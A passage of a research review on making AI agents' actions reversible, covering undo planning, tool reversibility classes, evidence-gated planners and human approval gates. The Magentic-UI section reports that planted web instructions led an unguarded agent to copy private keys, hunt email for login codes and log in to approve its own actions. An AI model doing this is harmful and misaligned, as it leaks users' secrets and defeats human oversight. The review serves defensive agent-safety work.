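Finding a plan that undoes a step is itself a planning problem. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, reviews the complexity results for uniform reversibility over all states. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as classical planning. It is NP-complete if the length of the reverse plan may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. A program can then check a proposed reverse plan quickly, but no known method finds one quickly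 in every case. Undo sequences for office software are usually short, so the larger obstacle in practice is probably that nobody has written a complete formal model of the tools.

Where a model exists, reversibility gives a guarantee that the test for agreed steps cannot. Suppose a step costs *c* and leads from *s* to *s′*, and the agent can always return to *s* at a cost of at most *k*. For any goal *g*, it could go back and then follow its original best plan, so

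```
h*(s', g) ≤ k + h*(s, g)
```

The extra cost of the step, as defined for the file clean-up, is therefore at most *c* + *k* under every candidate goal, including goals that nobody has written down. The guarantee covers only what the state records. In the clean-up, the marker `was-copied` makes copying irreversible, because no action removes it. If the designer leaves the marker out, the same test classifies copying as reversible.

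### When undoing can fail or cost too much

Some actions have several possible outcomes, and so do the actions that might undo them. Med and colleagues use the example of airing a room by opening its door and window, where closing the window afterwards may break it. They call an action *weakly reversible* if the agent has some chance of getting back from every outcome, and *strongly reversible* if it is certain to get back eventually. Airing the room is only weakly reversible here. If closing the window is safe once the door is shut, airing becomes strongly reversible, as long as the agent shuts the door first.

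An action that can be undone eventually may still take a long time to undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, JPMorgan Chase, November 2026) adds a cost limit to these definitions. It calls an action *k-bounded* if the agent can undo it within a budget *k*. The weak budget assumes that the undoing goes as well as possible, while the strong budget covers the worst case. Both must allow for every outcome of the original action.

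Their example is a shopping agent. Returning a delivered item costs 10, and every other action costs 1.

| Action | What happened | Way back | Cost if all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add item to cart | The item is in the cart | Remove it | 1 |
| Add item to cart | The item became unavailable | Search again | 1 |
| Place order | The order has not shipped | Cancel, search, add to cart | 3 |
| Place order | The order has shipped | Return, search, add to cart | 12 |

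Adding an item has a strong budget of 1, so the agent can do it freely. Placing an order has a weak budget of 12 but no finite strong budget, because restoring the cart requires adding the item again, which may fail any number of times. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before taking any action without an acceptable strong budget.

The worst-case cost of undoing a step can be far higher than the average. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate average costs, because their planning models contain no probabilities. Suppose that adding an item fails one time in ten. The return costs 10 and each attempt to add the item costs 2, so undoing a shipped order costs 10 + 2/0.9, or about 12.2, on average. That is barely more than the weak budget, although the worst case has no limit. A user who never wanted the item would be satisfied with the return alone, so restoring the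 exact earlier state can cost more than satisfying any of the readings.

Canonaco and colleagues tried their method on 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks. They found a possible way to undo 900 of them and proved 158 irreversible, but could not classify the other 813 (43%), even with a complete formal model. Of the 900, 383 had a finite strong budget, which was never more than 2 when every action cost 1. Another 506 had an undo plan that was certain to succeed eventually but had no upper limit on cost, and 504 of these came from a single domain. The method considers only undo plans that stay within the variables named in the action's preconditions, so a lower-cost one may exist.

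### Five classes for real tools

Waghmare and Sufi avoid the search by having people declare each tool's reversibility class in advance. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
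| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | 115 |

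Of the 203 tools that change anything, only 49 are in R1 or R2, and more than half are in R4. If these labels are roughly right, a staged agent using such tools has few reversible or compensable steps to choose from, and much of its early work will be reading.

R1 depends on the three requirements from the first section: a full record, the agent's own ability to write it back, and no outside exposure. The record supplies the information the agent lacked in the lamp example. The second requirement means the agent must be able to restore the old state using only actions it has the authority to take. An audit log, for instance, may record the old value of a setting that only an administrator can change. The third requirement accounts for the effects on people whom a planning model usually leaves out. For example, deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it.

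The class also depends on what the agent asks the tool to do. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect, and a list of rules can lower the class for narrower uses, such as running a file-editing tool in preview mode, which changes nothing. The rules must identify forms of call that are known to be safe, because a call with no obviously dangerous word in it can still be unsafe. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes. Unknown calls go into R4 unless their developers have supplied hints from a trusted source.

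An operator can lower a call's class to R1 by arranging a backup, but the original class applies unless the backup succeeds before the call. A backup can't help with calls that disclose information to outsiders. It can also conflict with one of the readings, as it did in the file clean-up, so the agent has to check that the backup is an agreed step before relying on it.

### How reliable the labels are

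Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their rules, and the program returned the expected class every time. They had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so this shows only that the program applies the rules as written.

Comparing the classes with the tool developers' own labels is more informative. MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as able to affect the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes and could compare 481 tools. The hint-based class differed from the original class for 118 of them, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. Some disagreement was unavoidable because no combination of hints corresponds to R2.

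If the agent asks for approval for tools in R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry would change whether it asks for 61 tools. For 20 of these, it would ask if it used the registry but not if it used the hints. Developers marked ten of those 20 as read-only, but the registry places them in R4. Either source may be wrong when the two disagree. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance, and all its entries still have draft status.

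Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The 51% match rate does not measure the registry's accuracy, because the review was not independent and some of the proposed ratings contained mistakes.

The disagreement was greatest in R1, which matters most to a staged agent because it is the only class whose suggested policy lets an agent change things without asking first or keeping to a budget. The sample included all 31 R1 tools. The review left one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Across the whole review, the differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who would be able to reverse it. A general registry cannot contain these facts because they depend on the particular workplace.

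### Finer classes did not reduce the number of prompts

Using five reversibility classes might spare users some interruptions, since a simple rule that requires approval before every write also interrupts them for harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, by counting the calls at which each rule would have required approval.

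| Rule | Approval points in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes | 1,904 | 29 |
| Reversibility Classes with backups | 1,903 | 29 |

The finer classes added nine prompts, and both rules would have interrupted the user about 1.6 times per run. In each of the 1,112 customer-service runs, which covered airlines, shops and telecoms, the two rules produced the same number of prompts. Backups removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs, but Waghmare and Sufi simulated backups only for additions to files, and just one addition in those runs qualified.

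The last column comes from runs in which text planted in the agent's data had led it to carry out an attacker's instructions. The classes stopped 11 extra actions, all because they treated fetching a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read data. Treating web visits as ordinary reading brought the figure back to 18. The benefit in this test therefore came entirely from this disclosure rule, not from the distinction between restorable and compensable steps.

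The replay also could not show what would have happened after a prompt. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) ran agents with a working gate on the same customer-service benchmark, although its gate refuses a call outright instead of asking. A person first lists which tools undo which others, and how much is lost in each undo. For each proposed change, the gate looks for an undo sequence and scores it from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. It refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.8.

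Average task reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six did worse on shop tasks, including gpt-oss-120B, whose reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The two strongest models did worse on airline tasks too. Task reward does not measure how much harm the gate prevented, and Kang and colleagues note that some of the gains may come from refusing calls in general. Still, many legitimate requests end in a step that nobody can fully undo. A gate that only refuses will block that step even when the user's intention is clear, so a staged agent needs some way to let it through, such as asking a person, which a later section covers.

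### Reversibility decays while the agent waits

The planning definition of undoing is a return to the earlier state. This works if only the agent changes the world. On a shared server, colleagues keep working after the agent acts, so restoring the earlier state also removes the work they have done since.

Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague later changed it, and the researchers then tried three ways to reverse the agent's edit. Each result held for all four variants of the file.

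| Later change | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| To another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| To the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Merging compares the current file with both the saved copy and the agent's version to separate the agent's changes from other changes. When both affect the same line, a person has to decide.

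Undoing a database change can delete someone else's work and still appear to have succeeded. In SQLite, a small database system, an agent created a table and later undid this by deleting it. If a colleague had added a row in the meantime, that row was deleted too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared it with the original state would have reported a perfect undo. Changes to existing rows were easier to handle. The agent could save the old value and restore it only if the row still held the value the agent had written, which preserved later changes to that row and to others.

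In the tests with Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their files, the undo reversed the wrong change when a colleague had added a commit (a recorded set of changes) after the agent's. The documented way to undo a commit is to step the history back by one, so the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this error, but nothing was undone.

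These were small tests of cases the researchers picked, so they don't show how often undoing fails in practice. But they do show that a step can be restorable when the agent takes it but not later. The third requirement for R1 already implies this, because a step no longer meets it once an outsider acts on the changed state.

Besides other people's work, expiring backups can also make a step harder to undo over time. In the shopping example, reversing an order costs 3 before it ships and 12 afterwards, even if the agent does nothing in between.

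The decay matters for staged execution because the agent may have to wait for an answer. Suppose colleagues change a shared file at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that nobody changes it during a four-hour wait is *e*^(−0.4), or about 67%. An agent that edited the file early because the edit was reversible would face about a one-in-three chance of needing a merge, or a person's help, to undo it. The agent should recheck its labels whenever it replans, and delay reversible changes to shared material if making them early gains little. Listing and marking the files stays easy to undo if the agent keeps its marks in a separate list, since no colleague will then build on them.

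Whether a step can be undone can depend as much on its circumstances as on its timing. Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text boxes but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a rich editor, so a single label for "close tab" can't be right in every case. Zhai and colleagues use a coarser classification to work out what a late change of goal costs, and it has the same problem.

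### Whether capable agents can recover

Even with correct labels, the agent has to carry out the recovery. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compares how often agents complete a business task normally with how often they still complete it after a fault. Despite its name, it tests whether agents can repair the situation, not whether they can deliberately undo a finished task. For example, if a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, the agent sees an error, and if it simply tries again, the customer pays twice.

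The researchers paired every run that had a fault with a fault-free run, so they could distinguish agents that failed to recover from agents that could not do the task anyway. In the main study, two small Llama models worked on 12 tasks with lost confirmations. They succeeded in 83.5% of the fault-free runs and recovered from the fault in 46.7% of the pairs where the fault-free run had succeeded.

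Newer models did no better. When the system simply retried after an error, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of the normal runs but recovered in only 21% of the matching runs with a fault, and GLM-5.2 had almost the same results. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 12 tasks, and the 95% interval for Gemini's recovery rate is 3% to 44%.

Much of the failure came from the surrounding software. The retry rule repeated a failed call up to three times, regardless of the model's output. A common safeguard is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeated request, but only three of the 12 tasks used servers that supported such keys. When the researchers added support everywhere, recovery by the two newer models rose from 33% to 97%.

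The timing of the fault mattered too. The next table gives the recovery rates of the newer models on four tasks that involve several changes.

| Recovery method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking the state first helped a lot when the change was complete and only the confirmation was missing. When the fault occurred partway through, checking helped in only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment where the agent could see that the new service already existed. In another task, the agent failed even after checking, because the interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked further changes and the agent had no permitted way to fix this.

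A staged agent faces the same problem when it undoes a step, because the undo is itself a call that may fail or lose its confirmation. Repeating a refund, for example, could pay the customer twice. Sah and colleagues list faults while undoing a step as a type of failure but did not test them. They also did not measure how well an agent reverses completed work after learning that the user meant something else. Until someone measures this, an operator has little reason to assume that an agent that can archive 4,000 files can also restore them all.

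## A lunar repair planner that demands more evidence for irreversible steps

Once an agent knows which of its steps are irreversible, it can demand more evidence before taking them. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a repair rover's control system on this idea in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*. The rover may act on a guess if it can undo the step, but it must check every relevant fact first if it can't. Its goal is always clear, but the state of the equipment is uncertain. All the tests ran in simulation.

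### The repair

The rover maintains an uncrewed outpost near the Moon's south pole. A power unit has tripped, and trips again within seconds of a reset because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists one spare, but it doesn't work. The other suitable modules are in a live unit nearby, and removing one while the power is on permanently damages its connector, so flight rules require permission from Earth to do it. A reply takes about 308 seconds, mostly because people have to review the request, and Earth will soon sink below the horizon for 13 days.

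A foundation model (a large general-purpose model, here DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) diagnoses the fault and proposes steps. It receives a list of the rover's skills, but no table matching faults to remedies. A separate program, the executor, decides whether each step may run. This is *contingent planning*, in which some facts are unknown at the start and the plan can include sensing actions that reveal them.

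At first the executor accepts only surveyed information, such as where the equipment stands and which routes connect it. It treats the inventory as a record that may be wrong. Each of the 355 facts in a power repair is true, false or undecided, and only measurements can settle an undecided fact. If the model outputs that a slot holds a spare, the fact stays undecided until a sensor confirms it. The executor also measures the effects of every action, and marks an effect as undecided if the evidence is inconclusive.

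### Two standards of evidence

The method's name is *asymmetric knowledge-level replanning* (AKR). Its admissibility rule is

```
adm(a, κ):   κ ⊭ ¬l  for every l in pre(a)    if a is reversible
             κ ⊨ l   for every l in pre(a)    if a is irreversible
```

where pre(*a*) is the set of preconditions of action *a*, κ is what the executor currently knows, and κ ⊨ *l* means that this knowledge establishes *l*. A reversible action may run unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. An irreversible action may run only if all of them are known to be true. The two standards differ only when a precondition is undecided.

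Suppose the rover reaches for a spare part at its recorded slot. Nobody has checked that the part is there, but reaching is reversible, so the executor allows it. If the slot is empty, the rover loses a few seconds. The rover may guess each fact only once, and after a failed attempt it has to look before relying on that fact again.

Whether removing a module is reversible depends on whether the unit is live, which telemetry reports before every action without extra effort. If the unit is off, the removal is a reversible swap. If it is on, the removal is irreversible and permission from Earth becomes a precondition, so the executor withholds the removal until Earth replies to a request. In the meantime, the rover can do reversible work, such as taking the failed module out of the tripped unit.

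When an irreversible step has several undecided preconditions, the executor computes the sequence of sensing actions that settles them all before their deadlines using the fewest resources. If no such sequence exists, or operators on Earth refuse, the rover stops in a *certified hold*. The executor then identifies the blocked step, and a proof shows that no policy relying on established knowledge could take it during the rest of the mission.

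Huang, Wei and colleagues also prove that, if the measurements are correct and the action descriptions are complete, no irreversible action runs when one of its preconditions is false, no matter how bad the model's plan or the inventory is. The guarantee covers only written preconditions, so a removal that met them all would run even if it served no purpose.

### Which half of the rule does what

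The researchers compared AKR with two simpler rules, using the same model, skills and sensors. One requires verified preconditions before every action, as does the planner that Bonet and Geffner introduced in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*. The other allows any action whose preconditions are not known to be false. They ran each rule 27 times on nine missions that involved unexpected faults, an occupied destination or wrong records.

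| | AKR | Verify before every action | Guess before every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median time relative to the fastest run of the same mission | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Sets of checks before irreversible actions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Sets of checks before reversible actions | 0 | 21 | 0 |

In 21,000 quicker trials with error-free sensors, neither AKR nor the fully cautious rule ever took an irreversible step on a false precondition, while the guessing rule did so in about 7% of its trials. Safety therefore came entirely from the standard for irreversible steps, which AKR and the fully cautious rule share. The looser standard for reversible steps saved time.

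It also kept some missions solvable. Reading a part's serial plate requires an empty gripper, and a fully cautious rover that is holding something can't put the object down until it knows a shelf is free. In 29 of 30 sampled states of this kind, an exhaustive search found no plan.

Wrong records caused few of the guessing rule's dangerous steps. In 2,033 replayed trials that contained a dangerous step, the rover had never checked the false precondition in 1,405 and had got an inconclusive measurement of it in 616. A false inventory entry was responsible in the other 12.

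In 58 full simulations under AKR, the foundation model also proposed 19 irreversible steps with an undecided precondition, and the researchers inserted four more. The executor withheld all 23. The guessing rule carried out all 21 that arose in its own runs, and eight caused harm. Six of the eight were deliveries onto an occupied stand, which left the cargo on the ground where the rover couldn't pick it up.

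A check before an irreversible step usually took 5.7 seconds. In one delivery, however, the rover was already holding the cargo when it needed to read a plate, so it put the cargo back, read the plate and picked the cargo up again, which took more than 480 seconds. A reversible step can thus make later evidence slower to gather, and the rule doesn't prevent this because the model chooses the order of the steps. The model can also propose a request too late. In one of three runs with an early Earth-set, it did so 107 seconds after the last useful moment, and the rover had to hold.

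Two features of the tests favoured the system. The researchers stopped the mission clock while the model was reasoning, although its planning calls took 744 seconds in the median run, longer than the time available for contacting Earth in most missions. They also classed picking up and placing objects as reversible, which assumes that the action succeeds. The rover dropped items 10 times in 196 such actions and had no skill for retrieving them, which caused five AKR runs to fail.

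Sensor errors did less damage. About 0.7% of the sensed values in the full simulations were wrong. The quicker trials produced no dangerous step until the error rate reached 5%, when 2 of 1,000 trials contained one. Those trials drew errors independently, so they don't show what happens when one shadow distorts several measurements.

Procedures written in advance, which represent how spacecraft work today, completed none of the seven missions with unforeseen complications. AKR completed 20 of its 21 runs on those missions. On routine deliveries, the written procedures were much faster, taking about 470 seconds compared with 1,201 for AKR.

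### When a guess enters the plan as a fact

AKR depends on keeping guesses separate from knowledge, which a language model writing PDDL may not do. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how far models commit to facts they haven't observed. The goal is again clear in its main task, where an agent knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect.

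The *conservative formaliser* writes only observed facts into the PDDL file and plans as far as an unexplored room. The *aggressive formaliser* guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin, and rewrites the file when the environment rejects a move. Some aggressive runs also received statistics about the floor plans, for example that room 3 lay immediately west of room 8 in 83% of cases. A hybrid started with the aggressive formaliser and switched to the conservative one after a number of failures.

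Each cell gives the average number of failed attempts per problem, followed by the average number of calls to the model.

| Formaliser | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 3.11 / 4.20 | 2.89 / 3.90 | 2.88 / 4.46 |
| Aggressive with statistics | 2.03 / 3.10 | 2.11 / 3.11 | 2.10 / 3.59 |
| Hybrid with statistics | 2.24 / 4.23 | 1.82 / 4.14 | 1.36 / 3.97 |
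| Conservative | 1.59 / 5.84 | 0.29 / 4.91 | 0.32 / 4.68 |

For each model, the four versions solved similar shares of the problems. Guessing without statistics saved few calls and caused many more failures. Guessing with statistics saved more calls, but only the conservative version avoided failures from wrong guesses. Nearly all of DeepSeek's conservative failures came instead from not updating the agent's location in the file. On a harder household task, the conservative formalisers failed slightly more often than the aggressive ones, so caution doesn't make up for poor PDDL.

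The models treated likely connections nearly as facts. Ordinary PDDL has no way to mark a starting fact as 83% probable, so a guess and an observation look the same in the file. With the statistics, Gemini also contradicted known connections more often, 0.79 times per problem instead of 0.47, and sometimes reasserted a connection it had already found to be absent. The statistics were accurate, and the study did not test misleading ones.

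An executor that relied on such a file would treat every guess as verified, so AKR's stricter standard would give no protection. The file needs to record where each fact came from. The coin task couldn't reveal this danger because a rejected move changes nothing. Huang, Cao and colleagues recommend conservative planning when failures are serious or irreversible. However, they choose one strategy for a whole task or switch after failures, whereas AKR switches according to the action.

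### Evidence gates in software

The same separation can work without a formal model of the world. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, built ECLoop, which lets a coding agent read, search and run diagnostics freely but holds back its edits and final submission until the agent has gathered the required evidence. A language model derives the requirements from the bug report. For example, the agent may have to inspect every function that calls the one to be edited. Ordinary code then checks the log of the agent's actions, so the agent can't meet a requirement just by claiming to have done so.

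On 500 real software issues, ECLoop raised GPT-5-mini's solve rate from 56.2% to 68.0% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 80.6%, while using fewer tokens. In a 100-issue test with GPT-5-mini, removing only the gate cut the number solved from 68 to 58, so requiring evidence earlier also helped the model solve more issues.

ECLoop releases an action after holding it three times, even if evidence is still missing. That is tolerable for an edit to a working copy but would defeat the purpose of a gate before permanent deletion. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) accepts the opposite error, wrongly refusing an action, because a software agent can recover from it. ECLoop's conditions also depend on the wording of the issue report, and Xu and colleagues warn that a vague report may produce incomplete or irrelevant conditions. A gate built from the wrong reading could therefore open after the agent has checked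 the wrong things.

### From verified facts to readings

None of these experiments involved a goal with conflicting readings, so applying AKR's rule to them is an inference. If *G* is the set of candidate goals still in play, the adapted rule might be:

```
reversible step:    no precondition known false,
                    and right under at least one goal in G
irreversible step:  every precondition verified,
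                    and right under every goal in G
```

*A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* makes a similar distinction for cases where some facts are unknown. An *optimistic* plan reaches the goal in at least one case, while a *secure* plan reaches it from every possible starting state.

In the file clean-up, the agent could list and mark the files immediately but would delay the permanent deletion until the user had ruled out the archive. After that, it would only have to verify that it had the right files. The rule depends heavily on the labels, since it blocks copying only if the model includes the `was-copied` marker. Without the marker, the agent may make an unlawful copy because one reading calls for it.

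The adapted rule would also need a trustworthy list of readings. AKR's guarantee holds for any planner because designers fix the list of facts before the mission and sensors settle them. A language model would probably write the list of readings, which would put an untrusted component inside the safety check. If the model listed only "delete", deletion would be right under every listed reading, and the gate would allow it. The model's confidence also shouldn't be enough to remove a reading, just as the inventory can't settle a fact on the Moon.

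Evidence of what the user meant is harder to find. A sensor can establish that a unit is live, but the server may look the same whether the user wanted its files archived or erased. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this limit in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. If everything an agent may read is the same in two situations, the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question.

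In one test, two customers of an online shop had the same name and postcode, so a request could refer to either account. When the lookup tool returned only the wrong customer, agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. A tool that first required the user's street prevented this, and agents completed as many tasks as when there was only one such customer. This worked because the simulated user knew their street and the shop had it on record. A server's records may contain no comparable fact about why someone wants old files cleared. A retention schedule or an unpaid storage bill would make one reading of the request more likely without verifying it.

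The rover's request to Earth is the closest thing in the lunar model to a sensor for intentions. Permission there is a fixed yes or no that covers exactly one action, and a reply always comes if the rover asks in time. A user, however, may not answer, or may answer a different question. In the shop tests, the two newest models still made 14 changes after they had questioned an account. Ten of those changes followed an answer that was not enough to tell the customers apart, and none followed an answer that was.

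Some earlier work treats questions as a kind of sensing. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, the agent changes only those features that the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and selects which others to ask about. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* seeks to minimise the average number of questions needed to find a plan known to be safe or prove that none exists, much like AKR's cheapest checks and certified hold. A typical question is "Can I move box b1 away?" In this work, the goal is known but the permitted side effects are uncertain.

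Requiring a step to be right under every reading may also be too strict, because one far-fetched reading could block the agent indefinitely. A softer test is *minimax regret*, which picks the policy whose worst shortfall from the best possible result is smallest. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent questioned a simulated user about an unknown reward function and found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, though much about the function remained uncertain. An agent using this test could stop asking once the remaining readings made little difference. It would need to measure the loss under each reading on a common scale. AKR avoids this by treating every unverified precondition of an irreversible step as a reason to wait.

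## Approval gates: from Magentic-UI to guarded commits

The lunar rover needs permission from Earth for only one kind of step. An agent that browses the web or manages files meets possibly irreversible steps far more often, so its designers have to decide which steps need a person's approval, what that person sees, and how long the approval remains valid. The studies in this section test whether approval gates stop the right actions and how well people use them. They were not designed to test requests with conflicting readings.

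### Magentic-UI's action guard

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research in which a team of agents browses the web, writes code and handles files. The system first shows the user a plan in plain language, and work starts only after the user accepts it. From then on, every action passes through an *action guard*:

1. The developer marks each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling never is.
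2. An action that is never irreversible runs immediately.
3. An action that is always irreversible waits for the user to approve or reject it.
4. For an action that may be irreversible, a language-model judge looks at the specific proposal and decides whether the user has to approve it.

The middle group needs a judge because the same type of action can have very different effects. A click might open a menu or submit a payment. Waghmare and Sufi handle such cases with written rules that treat unknown calls as irreversible, whereas the action guard uses a model to assess each one.

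Mozannar and colleagues switched the guard off for their benchmark tests, so the task scores don't measure its effect. The evidence for it comes from a small user study and simulated attacks. In the study, 12 people each spent an hour with the system and ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Six of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which fits the example by Canonaco and colleagues, where that step is easy to undo. Two others preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary.

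Three participants found it excessive to have to approve a plan after requesting a change to it. Four wanted the approval prompt to offer a third option besides yes and no, and five wanted the system to ask more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified.

None of the 24 simulated attacks succeeded against the default system. When the researchers disabled the safeguards in a development version, instructions planted in web pages led the agent to copy private keys and search email for one-time login codes. The agent also logged in to its own web interface to approve its own actions, which shows that a gate needs protection from the agent it controls. The comparison does not show how much protection came from the guard, because the default system also ran its agents in isolated containers and gave them a separate browser without the user's logins.

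### What guarded commits add

A simple approval prompt may leave no usable record of what the user agreed to. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues point out in *Guarded Commits* (2026) that a log entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify the content, sequence of steps or version of the rules her approval covered. Their main example is a coding agent that proposes a change to shared software. A reviewer checks the change and the test results, and the agent's system then merges the change into the main version. They treat this merge as irreversible.

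A *guarded commit* turns the approval into a record that software checks just before the irreversible action:

1. A transaction manager fixes the current version of the approval policy and the part of the plan that leads to the action. A validator confirms that every route to the action passes through a suitable approval step.
2. The reviewer sees a fixed bundle of evidence and can approve, edit or reject the proposal. The system stores the decision in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, together with the evidence, the policy version and a *hash* of the approved content. A hash is a short code computed from the content, and any edit changes it.
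3. When the agent requests the action, a program called the commit adapter compares the record with what is about to happen. It acts only if all the conditions below hold.

| What the adapter checks | When it blocks the action |
|---|---|
| Path | The agent left out a step of the validated plan, or took a route without the required approval |
| Policy and ledger | The decision belongs to a different policy version or an earlier state of the ledger |
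| Content | The content differs from what the reviewer approved |
| Reused or automatic decisions | An earlier approval rested on different evidence, the earlier reviewer no longer has the authority, or an automatic rule's own checks fail |

An approval therefore lapses when the things it depended on change. The adapter must also be the only program that holds the credential for the action, such as the key that permits a merge. Otherwise the agent could bypass the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands that can access the user's own credentials, so adding a ledger to such a tool would not be enough.

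### When the planner replans after approval

A staged agent replans after every step, so its current plan may differ from the one the user approved. In the file clean-up, suppose the user meant reading A and approves a plan to copy the 4,000 marked files to the archive and then delete the originals. Before copying anything, the agent finds an archive folder with the project's name. It records `(in-archive old)` as true and replans, and the optimal plan is now to delete the originals without copying them.

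Both plans use the same call to delete the files, so a gate that records only that the user approved the deletion would allow it. If the archive folder holds last year's files, the agent would then have destroyed the only copies. A guarded commit would block the deletion because the agent never performed the copying step in the approved plan.

The content check instead catches changes in which files a command would affect. If the command deletes everything older than 90 days and the user takes four hours to reply, more files will have passed the limit by then. The adapter would compare the new list of files with the approved one and refuse to run the command, provided the system stored the approved list and not just the command.

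This strictness could mean asking the user the same question after every replan. The design can avoid this in two ways. An approved plan can contain branches, so a change covered by a branch need not invalidate the approval. The system can also reuse an earlier decision if the relevant evidence is the same, writing a new record that points to the original.

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded cases from code review, translation and writing assistance to estimate how often reuse would help. Reusing decisions for exact matches would have avoided only 0.9% of the code reviews and 16.8% of the translation reviews. For writing suggestions the figure was 72.0%, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the writer had decided.

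Automatic rules did worse. One rule skipped human review for short translations that had passed basic checks and came from low-risk subjects. Human editors had changed the text in about 63% of the extra cases it would have skipped. The replay did not measure how serious each disagreement was, so many of those changes may have been minor.

All of this evidence comes from reconstructed records. The validator also sorted 999 artificial plans correctly, but nobody has compared guarded commits with an ordinary approval system in use. A valid record does not make the decision right. If the reviewer misunderstood what the agent was about to do, the adapter will still enforce the reviewer's decision.

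### Whether a yes runs and a no stops

An approval gate must ensure that approved actions happen and rejected actions do not. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these requirements separately, because an agent could avoid every rejected action by doing nothing, or complete every approved one by doing everything. They checked the resulting state of each system rather than relying on the agent's own account.

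| Test | Approved actions left unfinished | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Three models on online-shop tasks | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Public n8n workflows | Not counted | 4 of 59 |

In the first test, the models respected every rejection but sometimes lost track of an approval. One agent cancelled the first of two orders, then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. A few of these seven cases are defensible, since an agent that finds a different price should probably ask again.

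The CrewAI failures came from the framework that runs the agent, not from the model. CrewAI saved the approval during a pause, but when the work resumed after certain kinds of branching, it never put the approved step back in the queue. After the researchers fixed this, all 672 approved actions ran. The tests repeated 42 tasks under conditions likely to cause failures, so the 50% does not estimate how often CrewAI fails in ordinary use. Google's Agent Development Kit had a related fault. When a user approved two cancellations in one reply, only one ran, in all three tasks and with every model. Both ran when the user approved them in separate replies.

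n8n is a tool for building automated workflows, and people share their workflows publicly. In three of the four failures, the workflow waited for an answer and then went ahead without checking what the answer was. One of these published a social media post after the user had rejected it. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly but wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four passed a check that an approval step was present, so finding a gate in the design is no evidence that it works.

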